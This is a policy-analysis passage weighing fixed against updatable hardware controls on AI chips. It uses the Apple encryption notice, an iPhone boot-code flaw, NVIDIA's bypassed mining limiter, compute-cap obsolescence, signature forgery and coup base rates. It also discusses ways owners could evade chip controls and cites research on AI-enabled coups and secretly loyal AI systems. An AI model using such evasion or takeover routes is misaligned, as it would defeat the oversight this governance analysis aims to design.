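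The legal fight has lasted almost two years, much of it in secret. In early 2025 the British government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, to keep even the existence of Apple's lawsuit secret, and the tribunal refused. US officials then put pressure on the British government. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. Britain soon issued a new notice covering only British customers, in September 2025 according to the Financial Times. Apple's first lawsuit ended because the circumstances had changed, and the company filed another in July 2026.

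On November 19, 2026, the three judges hearing the case confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security, since officials had apparently already briefed newspapers about it. The government could also limit what Apple told different officials. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American attorney general and vice president but had barred it from giving Congress further details.

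The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, quotes a government spokesperson who says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires" it to keep the ability to do so. The spokesperson adds that judges and elected governments should make such decisions, not technology companies. The government has a serious argument, and many people who dislike the notice would still want the police to be able to search a murderer's backups with a warrant. But the secrecy made it very hard for voters to weigh that argument, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that recipients of other such notices are under the same gag.

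This episode is probably the best available test of the hope that foreign governments will protect a country's citizens from abusive chip rules. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reports that Britain dropped its first order after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, which had a lot of influence, and that the replacement covered only Apple's customers in the UK. The Financial Times had already quoted British officials as saying that the Americans were no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. So the US government protected its own citizens and then lost interest. American or Chinese approvers might likewise sign a British chip rule as soon as it exempted their own data centers.

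Britain's order also shows that a government can forbid a vendor from giving up its own access. Apple had designed a feature that left it with nothing to hand over, as a defender of fixed chips would want a manufacturer to do, and the government ordered it to restore its access. A government that disliked a chip with no update mechanism could similarly ban its sale or require manufacturers to add one to the next generation. It couldn't easily reach the chips already in use, though, so a fixed design would delay the captor by a few years.

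### Boot code that nobody can repair

Updatable devices usually have a part that nobody can update. When an iPhone starts, it runs boot code that Apple built permanently into the chip. This code checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after that, and so on. If Apple could change the boot code, an attacker could too, and none of the later checks could be trusted.

In September 2019, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in this boot code that let someone holding the phone run software that Apple had never signed. It affected every iPhone model from the 4S, released in 2011, to the X, released in 2017. Apple could not fix the flaw with an update, so the only complete remedy for owners was to buy another phone. Apple's newest phones had different boot code, but it was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw.

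The consequences for ordinary users were fairly mild. An attacker had to have the phone in hand, and the effect disappeared when the phone restarted. On models with Apple's separate security processor, the flaw did not reveal the passcode, so most of the data on a locked phone stayed encrypted. Police and forensic firms gained a useful tool, and owners who wanted to run unapproved software on their phones welcomed the flaw.

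An AI chip's owner would be in a much stronger position than a phone thief. The person with a motive to break a chip control usually owns the chip, so needing physical access is no obstacle. An exploit that must be reapplied after each restart is only a nuisance to a data center. If the guarantee processor's boot code had a similar flaw, an owner could load firmware that ignored the ruleset, reported false counts of operations, or never checked for a license. The keyholders could not fix this by signing new versions, because the chip would no longer be checking signatures.

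A flaw in the boot code would damage a fixed control and an updatable one about equally, which weakens one of the arguments for updates. Petrie and colleagues count on firmware updates to repair flaws found after sale, but updates can't reliably repair the part of the code that decides whether to accept them. If old AI chips take roughly three to four years to stop mattering, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a flaw in the boot code could undermine an agreement for that long.

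Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the fixed part very small, since a few hundred lines of code are much easier to check than a few million. Petrie's use of several independent designs for his security blocks would also help, because one mistake would not compromise all of them. But the permanent limits on future updates that Dalrymple wanted would make the fixed part bigger, adding places for a mistake that nobody could fix.

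### NVIDIA's mining limit

The closest precedent for a rule about what an AI chip may compute came from NVIDIA. In early 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which involves repetitive calculations that the cards do well. NVIDIA announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. Miners could buy a separate line of NVIDIA products instead.

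NVIDIA alone controlled the limit, which no government had asked for and customers had no vote on. It said it would not slow down cards it had already sold, although it could presumably have tried to through the drivers, the software that lets a computer use the card. It had a commercial reason for restraint, since slowing the cards would have angered their owners, but a ministry that controlled update keys would not have to worry about losing customers.

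NVIDIA described the protection as a secure handshake between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip itself, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, the company released a test driver containing code from internal development, which removed the limit on some computers. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies, and their cards still accepted it. The company later shipped versions of the RTX 3060 that would not work with that driver.

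In this case, the organization with the strongest interest in keeping the limit switched it off by mistake. Nobody had stolen a key or given an order, whereas discussions of capture tend to assume that bad rules are made with bad intent. A similar mistake in an AI ruleset could release thousands of chips from a training cap overnight. Rollback protection would prevent owners from returning to the faulty version after installing a corrected one, but they would have no reason to install the correction. Making the faulty version expire would force them to install it, but would also bring back the off-switch.

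Requiring several approvers to sign would make such an accident less likely, since each could test the release, but it would also slow the correction if one happened. A fixed limit doesn't depend on a driver, so it can't be lifted by accident. However, miners also got around NVIDIA's limit without an accident. They first found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and in May 2022, about 15 months after the limit first appeared, a popular mining program restored all of it. These were ordinary consumer cards without a secure enclosure, so a flexHEG should last longer. But the miners wanted only a modest profit, and a government trying to win an AI race would spend much more.

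The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining. Within weeks, NVIDIA's ordinary drivers no longer enforced it. This is a small point in favor of updatable controls. If the limit had been wired into the chip, those cards would still be checking for a kind of mining that no longer exists. The check would do little harm unless it mistook a new scientific program for mining and halved its speed, which the owner could not fix.

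### What so few cases can't prove

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Apple's fight with the FBI became news because Apple refused and published its reasons. The government's brief cites court orders from 2014 requiring manufacturers to try to unlock phones, and hardly anyone outside the legal profession has heard of them. The British case is even more skewed because the law forbids companies to reveal the notices they receive, so a company that quietly complied would not appear here. Clipper and the mining limit are famous because they failed in embarrassing ways, and controls that worked without incident get much less attention.

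Nobody in these cases seems to have used a device control to attack a domestic political rival, but that is mildly reassuring at best. The Clipper scheme had almost no users, so there was little to abuse. The other three, Apple's signing key, the British notice and NVIDIA's driver, were all under governments or companies that courts and newspapers could still criticize. Even if these three were a random sample of all such powers, finding no abuse among them would be weak evidence, because if 63% of such powers ended in abuse, a sample of three would still show none about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.051). So the yearly chance of capture in the break-even model could be anywhere in the table, or outside it.

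The devices also differ from AI chips in ways that could favor either fixed or updatable controls. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and sells to hundreds of millions of people who care about the privacy of their phones, whereas a small firm contracted to sign chip updates might quickly give in to government pressure. AI chips sit in a few thousand data centers, so a government might find their owners more easily than it could find phone users, but those owners have lawyers and might be harder to bully.

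These devices lacked some of the most important features of the proposed designs. None needed signatures from rival governments, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a quorum of states would hold together. None stopped working when a license expired. None had a fixed limit on use, since Apple's fixed boot code did not limit use and NVIDIA's limit was not fixed. The cases therefore don't include the example a defender of fixed-function chips would most like to see, a cap wired into millions of devices and left there while the technology around it changed.

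## How quickly a fixed rule would go out of date

The main premise of people who want updatable chips is that a cap set at the factory will soon be wrong. Measurements of AI progress give a rough idea of how quickly such a cap would become outdated.

### A cap of 10^26 operations

Suppose several governments agree that any model needing more than 10^26 operations to train is too dangerous, and manufacturers build that limit into every new AI chip. The number is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with fewer operations.

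The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about sixfold a year, according to the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then compared LLaMA models within the same family, which share a training recipe, to measure how much ability rises with extra computing. The best models had improved faster than extra computing could explain, and Ho and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms.

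The table applies that rate to a model that initially needs exactly 10^26 operations. It assumes an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40% of its peak, and costs $40,000.

| Years after the cap is set | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $190 million |
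| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $32 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 | $5 million |

After three years, a developer could build the model that worried the governments with less than half a percent of the permitted operations. A run that used all of them would produce a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^28 operations to train when the cap was set.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on three LLaMA families, which separately give gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Even at fourfold, the three-year figure is 1.6 × 10^24, so the cap would still be about 64 times too loose.

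A cap that goes out of date this quickly could still slow AI down. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and that better algorithms alone would give about 0.3. If training runs stopped growing, progress might continue at a little over half its usual speed. It could be slower, since researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, or faster if the cap pushed them to look harder. A government that wanted a few extra years to prepare might accept this, but one that wanted to keep a particular ability out of reach would not.

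### What the 2026 models used

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A chip with a cap of 10^26 operations would have allowed all of those.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that it is really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing if frontier models need less computing than people thought. Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, which seemed safe as long as the authorities were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If less computing is enough, smaller and unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could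 not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably used more. He supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that algorithms found since then are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would now take about 10^26. On those guesses, a cap of 10^26 would have blocked Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it but would allow an equivalent model today.

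Nesov's guesses also show how hard it is to choose the right cap in the first place. He had estimated the computing behind an earlier group of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 operations, then halved that figure after Anthropic's disclosure. A government that based its cap on outside estimates might have started with the wrong number.

Abilities also seem to be growing faster than they were. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Some of that growth comes from bigger training runs, so the growth rate can't be taken as the rate at which a cap loosens.

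The change in the speed of AI progress matters more to a chip designer than the speed itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best scores on its index of abilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year at about the same time. Someone who designed a cap in early 2024 and planned three years ahead would have expected a gain of about one unit, but at the faster pace the gain would be about two. That error of about one unit is nearly twice the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

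### When a cap becomes too strict

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many developers. As computing gets cheaper, training runs that only the largest laboratories could afford become ordinary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October to a draft safety bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He says Anthropic wrote the bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expects the threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

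Kaplan's disclosure weakens the complaint a little, because a threshold of 10^25 is closer to current frontier models than many people believed. But Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more companies every year. He would want to raise it as the frontier advances. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, would want to lower it, because less computing will be enough to produce that ability next year. Updatable chips allow either change, but the authorities would still have to agree on which one to make.

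The unit of measurement can also go out of date. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with shorter 8-bit ones, which are faster and less precise. If a hardwired counter treats an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, and researchers then learn to train equally good models with 8-bit numbers, the cap effectively doubles. Chip design gives developers another reason to use 8-bit numbers. Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, compared with the usual factor of two.

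In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this is much better than measuring computing alone, because so much of the recent speedup comes from using computing more efficiently. Kaplan likes pretraining loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

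If governments adopted such a limit, a chip with a hard-wired operation counter could not enforce it. A guarantee processor that runs general-purpose code might be able to, for example by testing the model on a standard text partway through training. This is probably better evidence for updatable chips than the sixfold figure, because a designer can allow for a number that changes over time but not easily for a measure that nobody has proposed yet.

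### How old the rule is when it matters

Petrie and Aarne allow four to eight years for a new hardware control to take over, and a fixed rule would go out of date during that time. At sixfold a year, a cap chosen on the first day would be about 750 times too loose after 3.7 years. Over eight years the factor would be more than a million, which mostly shows that eight years is too far to extrapolate.

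Manufacturers could avoid part of the delay by designing the counter first and writing the cap into each chip just before sale, using antifuses, tiny links that can be set only once. Petrie considered this method for the public keys in his off-switch but preferred to wire them into the circuit, because a step after manufacturing creates a chance to load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. A cap written this way would be current when the chip was sold but fixed for the rest of the chip's life.

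The cap could also follow a timetable. A chip could lower its own limit sixfold every year according to an internal clock, and nobody could change the schedule. After three years, the limit would be about 3.4 times too loose if efficiency had actually improved ninefold a year, and 3.4 times too strict if it had improved fourfold. Either error is much smaller than the 216-fold error of a cap that never moves. The clock would need protection, since an owner who could turn it back would restore the old limit. The timetable would also keep tightening even if the danger never appeared. By the third year it would forbid runs that 134 H100s could finish in 100 days, which would affect many ordinary companies.

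The fixed rule could also be put on a replaceable part. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, could be swapped for one containing a guarantee processor. A government could then change the rule by replacing the cards instead of the AI chips. Doing so in thousands of data centers would be slow and conspicuous, which is an advantage if the worry is capture. But a replaceable part is also easier for an owner to disconnect, and an enclosure that destroys the chip when opened would stop both cheats and inspectors who need to replace the card.

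### Whether updates would keep up

Updatable rules help only if someone updates them in time. The table shows the factor by which a cap on training becomes too loose between updates.

| Time between changes | Efficiency improves 4× a year | 6× a year | 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 18 months | 8 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 years | 64 | 216 | 729 |

If authorities took three years to agree on each new number, they would update it no faster than a manufacturer that fixed it at the factory and changed it only in the next generation of chips. Such delays could easily happen if every approver had to sign, even with expiry dates to hurry the most reluctant one. But the authorities' changes would reach old chips as well as new ones, unlike the manufacturer's.

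These measurements settle one input to the break-even model for this rule, because a flat cap on training is almost certain to need changing within ten years. If the chance is 100%, the authorities change the cap well half the time, and the yearly chance of capture is 1%, fixed chips are better only when the added harm from a capture is more than 5.2 times the benefit of a good change. If the authorities succeed only a fifth of the time, the threshold falls to 2.1 times. Fast progress makes updating more necessary, but it also makes good updates less likely because the authorities have to act quickly.

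Frequent updates may also make capture easier to hide. If a cap needs lowering every three months, signing the technical document that lowers it becomes routine for officials. A faction that wanted to slip in an exemption for its own data centers would have forty chances in ten years.

### A limit on cluster size

A cap on cluster size ages differently because it isn't based on a count of operations. At the same assumed speed, a pod of 72 H100s would do about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. That is 1/400 of what a model requiring 10^26 operations needs, a gap that efficiency gains of sixfold a year would close in about 3.3 years. An owner willing to run the pod for a whole year could train the model after about 2.6 years.

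The cluster limit therefore begins much tighter than a cap of 10^26 and takes a few years to become as loose. It may also fail suddenly, because a new method for training over slow links could remove most of its strength at once, on every chip sold. The rate of ordinary algorithmic progress is little help in predicting when someone might find such a method. The limit could instead become too strict, because if the models that businesses rely on grow too large to run inside one pod, the chips will become useless for serving them. Owners would then have a reason to replace the chips early, which would at least retire the old rule.

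### Signatures that stop being safe

Chips that accept licenses or updates depend on cryptography, which can also go out of date. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

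They said that the findings are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three days earlier, a notice signed by the NSA alone had called the discoveries a significant threat, while a statement from three agencies including the NSA had found no immediate and widespread threat.

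Petrie's main design for an off-switch checks licenses with ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves. It is unclear from the joint statement whether elliptic curves are affected, so the design may be sound. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, mostly by replacing software. Petrie's chip couldn't be updated that way, because the signature check and the public key are both part of the circuit. Replacing either means making a new chip, and a chip sold this month could still be in use in 2030.

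If someone learned to forge the signatures that a wired-in off-switch accepts, chip owners could write their own licenses and the control would stop working, even for anyone who had captured it. Forged signatures would be worse on an updatable chip, because the forger could write new rules for it. Requiring several approvers would not help if they all used the same signature method, since a single mathematical discovery would break all their signatures. If each approver used a different method, a forger would have to break them all.

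The authorities can repair updatable chips if they act before the forger does. They could use the old signatures one last time to install a check based on the new standards. The repair would not change the boot code, and unwilling owners would refuse it unless their chips stopped working without it.

Allowing updates only to the cryptography would still leave a risk of capture, because whoever can replace the signature check can also replace the keys it accepts, and so decide who signs from then on. On a chip with operating licenses, they could shut off customers. A speed limit built into the wiring between pods avoids the problem because it has no signature to forge, although any electronic check of which chips belong to a pod would need a signature.

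Petrie's remedy is to mix methods. Some security blocks would use ECDSA, others would use different algorithms, several of them resistant to quantum computers, and a few would use no cryptography at all. Each block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each license would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After five years of monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would have seen at most about half the bits. Guessing the roughly 25 unseen bits in each new request would take about a year at one guess a second.

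An owner who could fool only one kind of block would still have a chip that didn't work. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of three methods had a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. Independence is doubtful now that AI systems are finding such weaknesses, since the same system might find several in a few months. Mixing kinds of block also makes accidents more likely. If the authority loses the keys for one kind, the whole chip stops even though the other blocks still work.

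Under an international agreement, it would also matter who learns of a weakness first. The two companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. If the weakness had been in the signatures on a treaty's chips, the US would have known before the other approvers that their signatures could be forged. There is no evidence that anyone would have used this knowledge to forge them, but China could not have checked, and it would probably refuse to rely on a single signature method afterward.

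### Old chips without any control

Both fixed and updatable rules weaken if enough uncontrolled chips remain in use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that growth continued, every new chip had a control from today, and nobody retired any old chips, the chips without a control would make up 38% of total capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three.

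Those shares are misleading because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain fraction of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that total as equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A run of 10^26 operations needs 29,000, or about one in 700, and three years later the same model might need only 134. People most eager to escape the rules are also the most likely to collect old chips.

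Aarne and Petrie expected that bad actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but that this would not stop authorities from governing the most powerful models. That was reasonable in April 2025 and still is if the danger lies in having a lead. A group with 134 old chips could train the frontier model of three years earlier, but states watching each other would care more about the current one. The argument fails if the danger is an ability that is harmful at any date, such as helping to design a weapon. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October the best models anyone can download were only 6–7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. Lowering a cap on new chips would do little about such dangers from old chips, even if the approvers signed promptly.

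## How far governments can be trusted with the power

People who fear updatable chips usually assume that some government will eventually abuse the update power. The break-even model depends heavily on the yearly chance of such abuse, which so far has only been guessed. Political scientists have counted coups and democratic breakdowns for decades, and their counts at least show which guesses are reasonable.

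### Coups and democratic decline

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published one of the standard lists of coups in 2011. They count any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of government, and treat it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The number of independent countries grew from about 80 to more than 190 over those years, so the chance of a successful coup averaged roughly 2.6% per country per year.

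Coups are less common now. From 2020 to 2025, soldiers took power twice in Mali, twice in Burkina Faso, and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Myanmar, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Those 11 coups in six years are a rate of just under 1% per country per year. None of these countries has a sizable AI industry.

A leader who already holds office can weaken the courts, the press and the election authority without a coup. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, tracks this gradual change by asking thousands of experts to score countries on measures such as fair elections, free speech and limits on the executive. Its 2025 *Democracy Report* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. It found that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. Of the 45, 27 were democracies when their decline began, and 18 of those had stopped being democracies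 by 2024.

If the 18 breakdowns in V-Dem's figures happened over about 15 years, among roughly 95 democracies, the rate was about 1.3% a year. The yearly rate has to be estimated because each country's decline began at a different time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since V-Dem's list leaves out countries that broke down and then settled into stable autocracy.

| Measure | Count | Rough chance per country per year |
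|---|---|---|
| Successful coups, 1950–2010 | 227 | 2.6% |
| Successful coups, 2020–2025 | 11 | 0.9% |
| Democracies that broke down during a current decline | 18 | 1.3% |
| Successful coups in the United States since 1789 | 0 | Probably below 1.3% |

The last row is an upper bound. If the chance of a coup in the United States had been 1.3% every year, the country would have had about a 5% chance of going 236 years without one.

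These rates are a poor guide to the risk that someone will capture the update keys for AI chips. Coups mostly happen in poor countries with weak institutions, but the United States and China would probably hold the most important keys. China is already a one-party state, so the party would control its keys from the start without having to capture them. The American record comes from a period when no office could switch off a large part of the economy's computing.

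An elected government can also misuse chip rules without any coup or breakdown. It might delay a critic's licenses for a few months and then lose the next election. Such abuse is presumably much more common than a permanent takeover, and much less harmful. To use invented numbers, if a lasting takeover has a 0.5% chance each year, and petty abuse has a 20% chance each year but does one hundredth as much harm, then petty abuse adds 40% to the expected harm from takeovers. Recent cases are a better guide to how common petty abuse is, because the coup data don't measure it.

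### Coups that need fewer people

The historical rates could also be too low for the future. The research group Forethought's study *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process the paperwork, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check, even in countries where a coup is now almost unthinkable.

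Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, and about someone secretly building such loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts. They also worry that a small group could have exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

Control over chips matters most when it gives one group exclusive access to computing. Suppose a faction controls 20% of a country's AI computing, and device-by-device licensing lets it shut down 90% of everyone else's. It would then hold 71% of the computing still running, without having bought any more chips. If the faction controlled only a flat cap on training, it could not do this, because the cap would limit its own chips too.

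Chip controls could also prevent some of these coups. Davidson and colleagues are concerned about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and a company would need a lot of computing to train a secretly loyal model. Chips that report how their owners use them would make it harder to do this in secret. This kind of verification therefore seems to reduce the danger from companies while adding fairly little to the danger from governments. Licensing also reduces the danger from companies, but it gives a faction inside the government a new tool.

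Their main remedy is to spread advanced AI around, for example by having governments buy it from several suppliers. Any one supplier is then less able to help a coup. But several suppliers give much less protection if all their chips need a license from the same office.

### Export licenses as leverage

The United States has the most authority of this kind and provides the clearest recent examples of its use. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell NVIDIA's H20 to China, although NVIDIA had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses. In August NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales, and the president said he had first asked for 20%. In December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with the government receiving 25%.

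Officials justified the sales by arguing that weaker chips would keep China's developers dependent on American technology. But the payments had little to do with that argument, and lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Within a few months, a power that Congress had created for national security had become a source of revenue. A government that can charge for an export license could presumably charge for an operating license too, and keep charging after the sale.

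The cases involving Anthropic are closer to the invented election case because the government was publicly quarreling with the company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military uses. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the law the Pentagon used as historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that the blacklisting was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

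On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China.

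David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's reasons. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

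It is hard to judge between these accounts, partly because the government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not help the government's case when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities.

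But some of what followed fits a sincere concern about security. On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users access Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The scrutiny also extended to OpenAI, which agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026).

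Anyone estimating the yearly chance of abuse would have to decide whether to count this case, and reasonable people would disagree. A faction using chip rules against a rival would probably also have a plausible security reason and some real evidence, so observers might never agree that capture had taken place.

The legal authority was doubtful too. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. In June the executive branch acted as if it already had the authority it needed. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, so no judge ruled on the question. A small cloud provider would be even less likely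 to sue.

One protection in this case was that the tool was crude. The order took the models away from everyone, including American businesses, and Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. The government therefore had a strong reason to settle, and it did so in 18 days. If it had been able to withhold licenses from a few of Anthropic's data centers, it would have done less damage to everyone else and faced less pressure to stop.

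In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for finer tools, arguing that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging a model's risks and remedies in proportion to them. He is probably right that a government with only one drastic option will use it badly. A milder remedy would be better for honest officials, but dishonest ones would find it easier to use quietly and often.

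A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the government to have a similar power, to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter involved no public standard and no published assessment. A government with update keys could skip both too, because a chip checks only an update's signature.

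### What the Chip Security Act allows

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their AI chips are. Smuggling gives lawmakers a strong reason to pass it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

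Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the bill, offered it as an addition to the House defense bill on June 28 (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under one clause, nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only in approved places.

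The Chip Security Act says only that it does not order a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, nevertheless claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

The difference matters because another part of the bill gives the Secretary discretion. Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce would study possible improvements, including any method it thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. It could then require any it found suitable. A Secretary who wanted chips to stop working without a license could argue that the Act allows this requirement but doesn't direct it. Opponents would answer that Congress had obviously meant to rule it out, and a court might agree.

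A court might not get to rule on this, however, because the bill applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts export decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. The bill also leaves the government's other powers under the 2018 law untouched. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly objected that the bill as originally drafted would require Commerce to assess further mechanisms that could check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off.

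Two other provisions affect whether officials could single someone out. The Secretary may require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of smuggling. This is sensible for catching smugglers, since a shell company in a smuggling hub deserves more checks than a large hospital in Germany, but officials could also impose heavier requirements on a customer they disliked. Americans are much better protected, because the Act does not apply to chips inside the United States. In the invented election case, officials could use this law against the opposition's cloud firm only if its data centers were abroad.

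The CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with the companies, which would contact the government only about credible evidence of smuggling. But the June text lets the Secretary verify where exported chips are, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman, who supports the bill but thinks it is too weak, wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would also help a captor, who needs to know which chips belong to whom.

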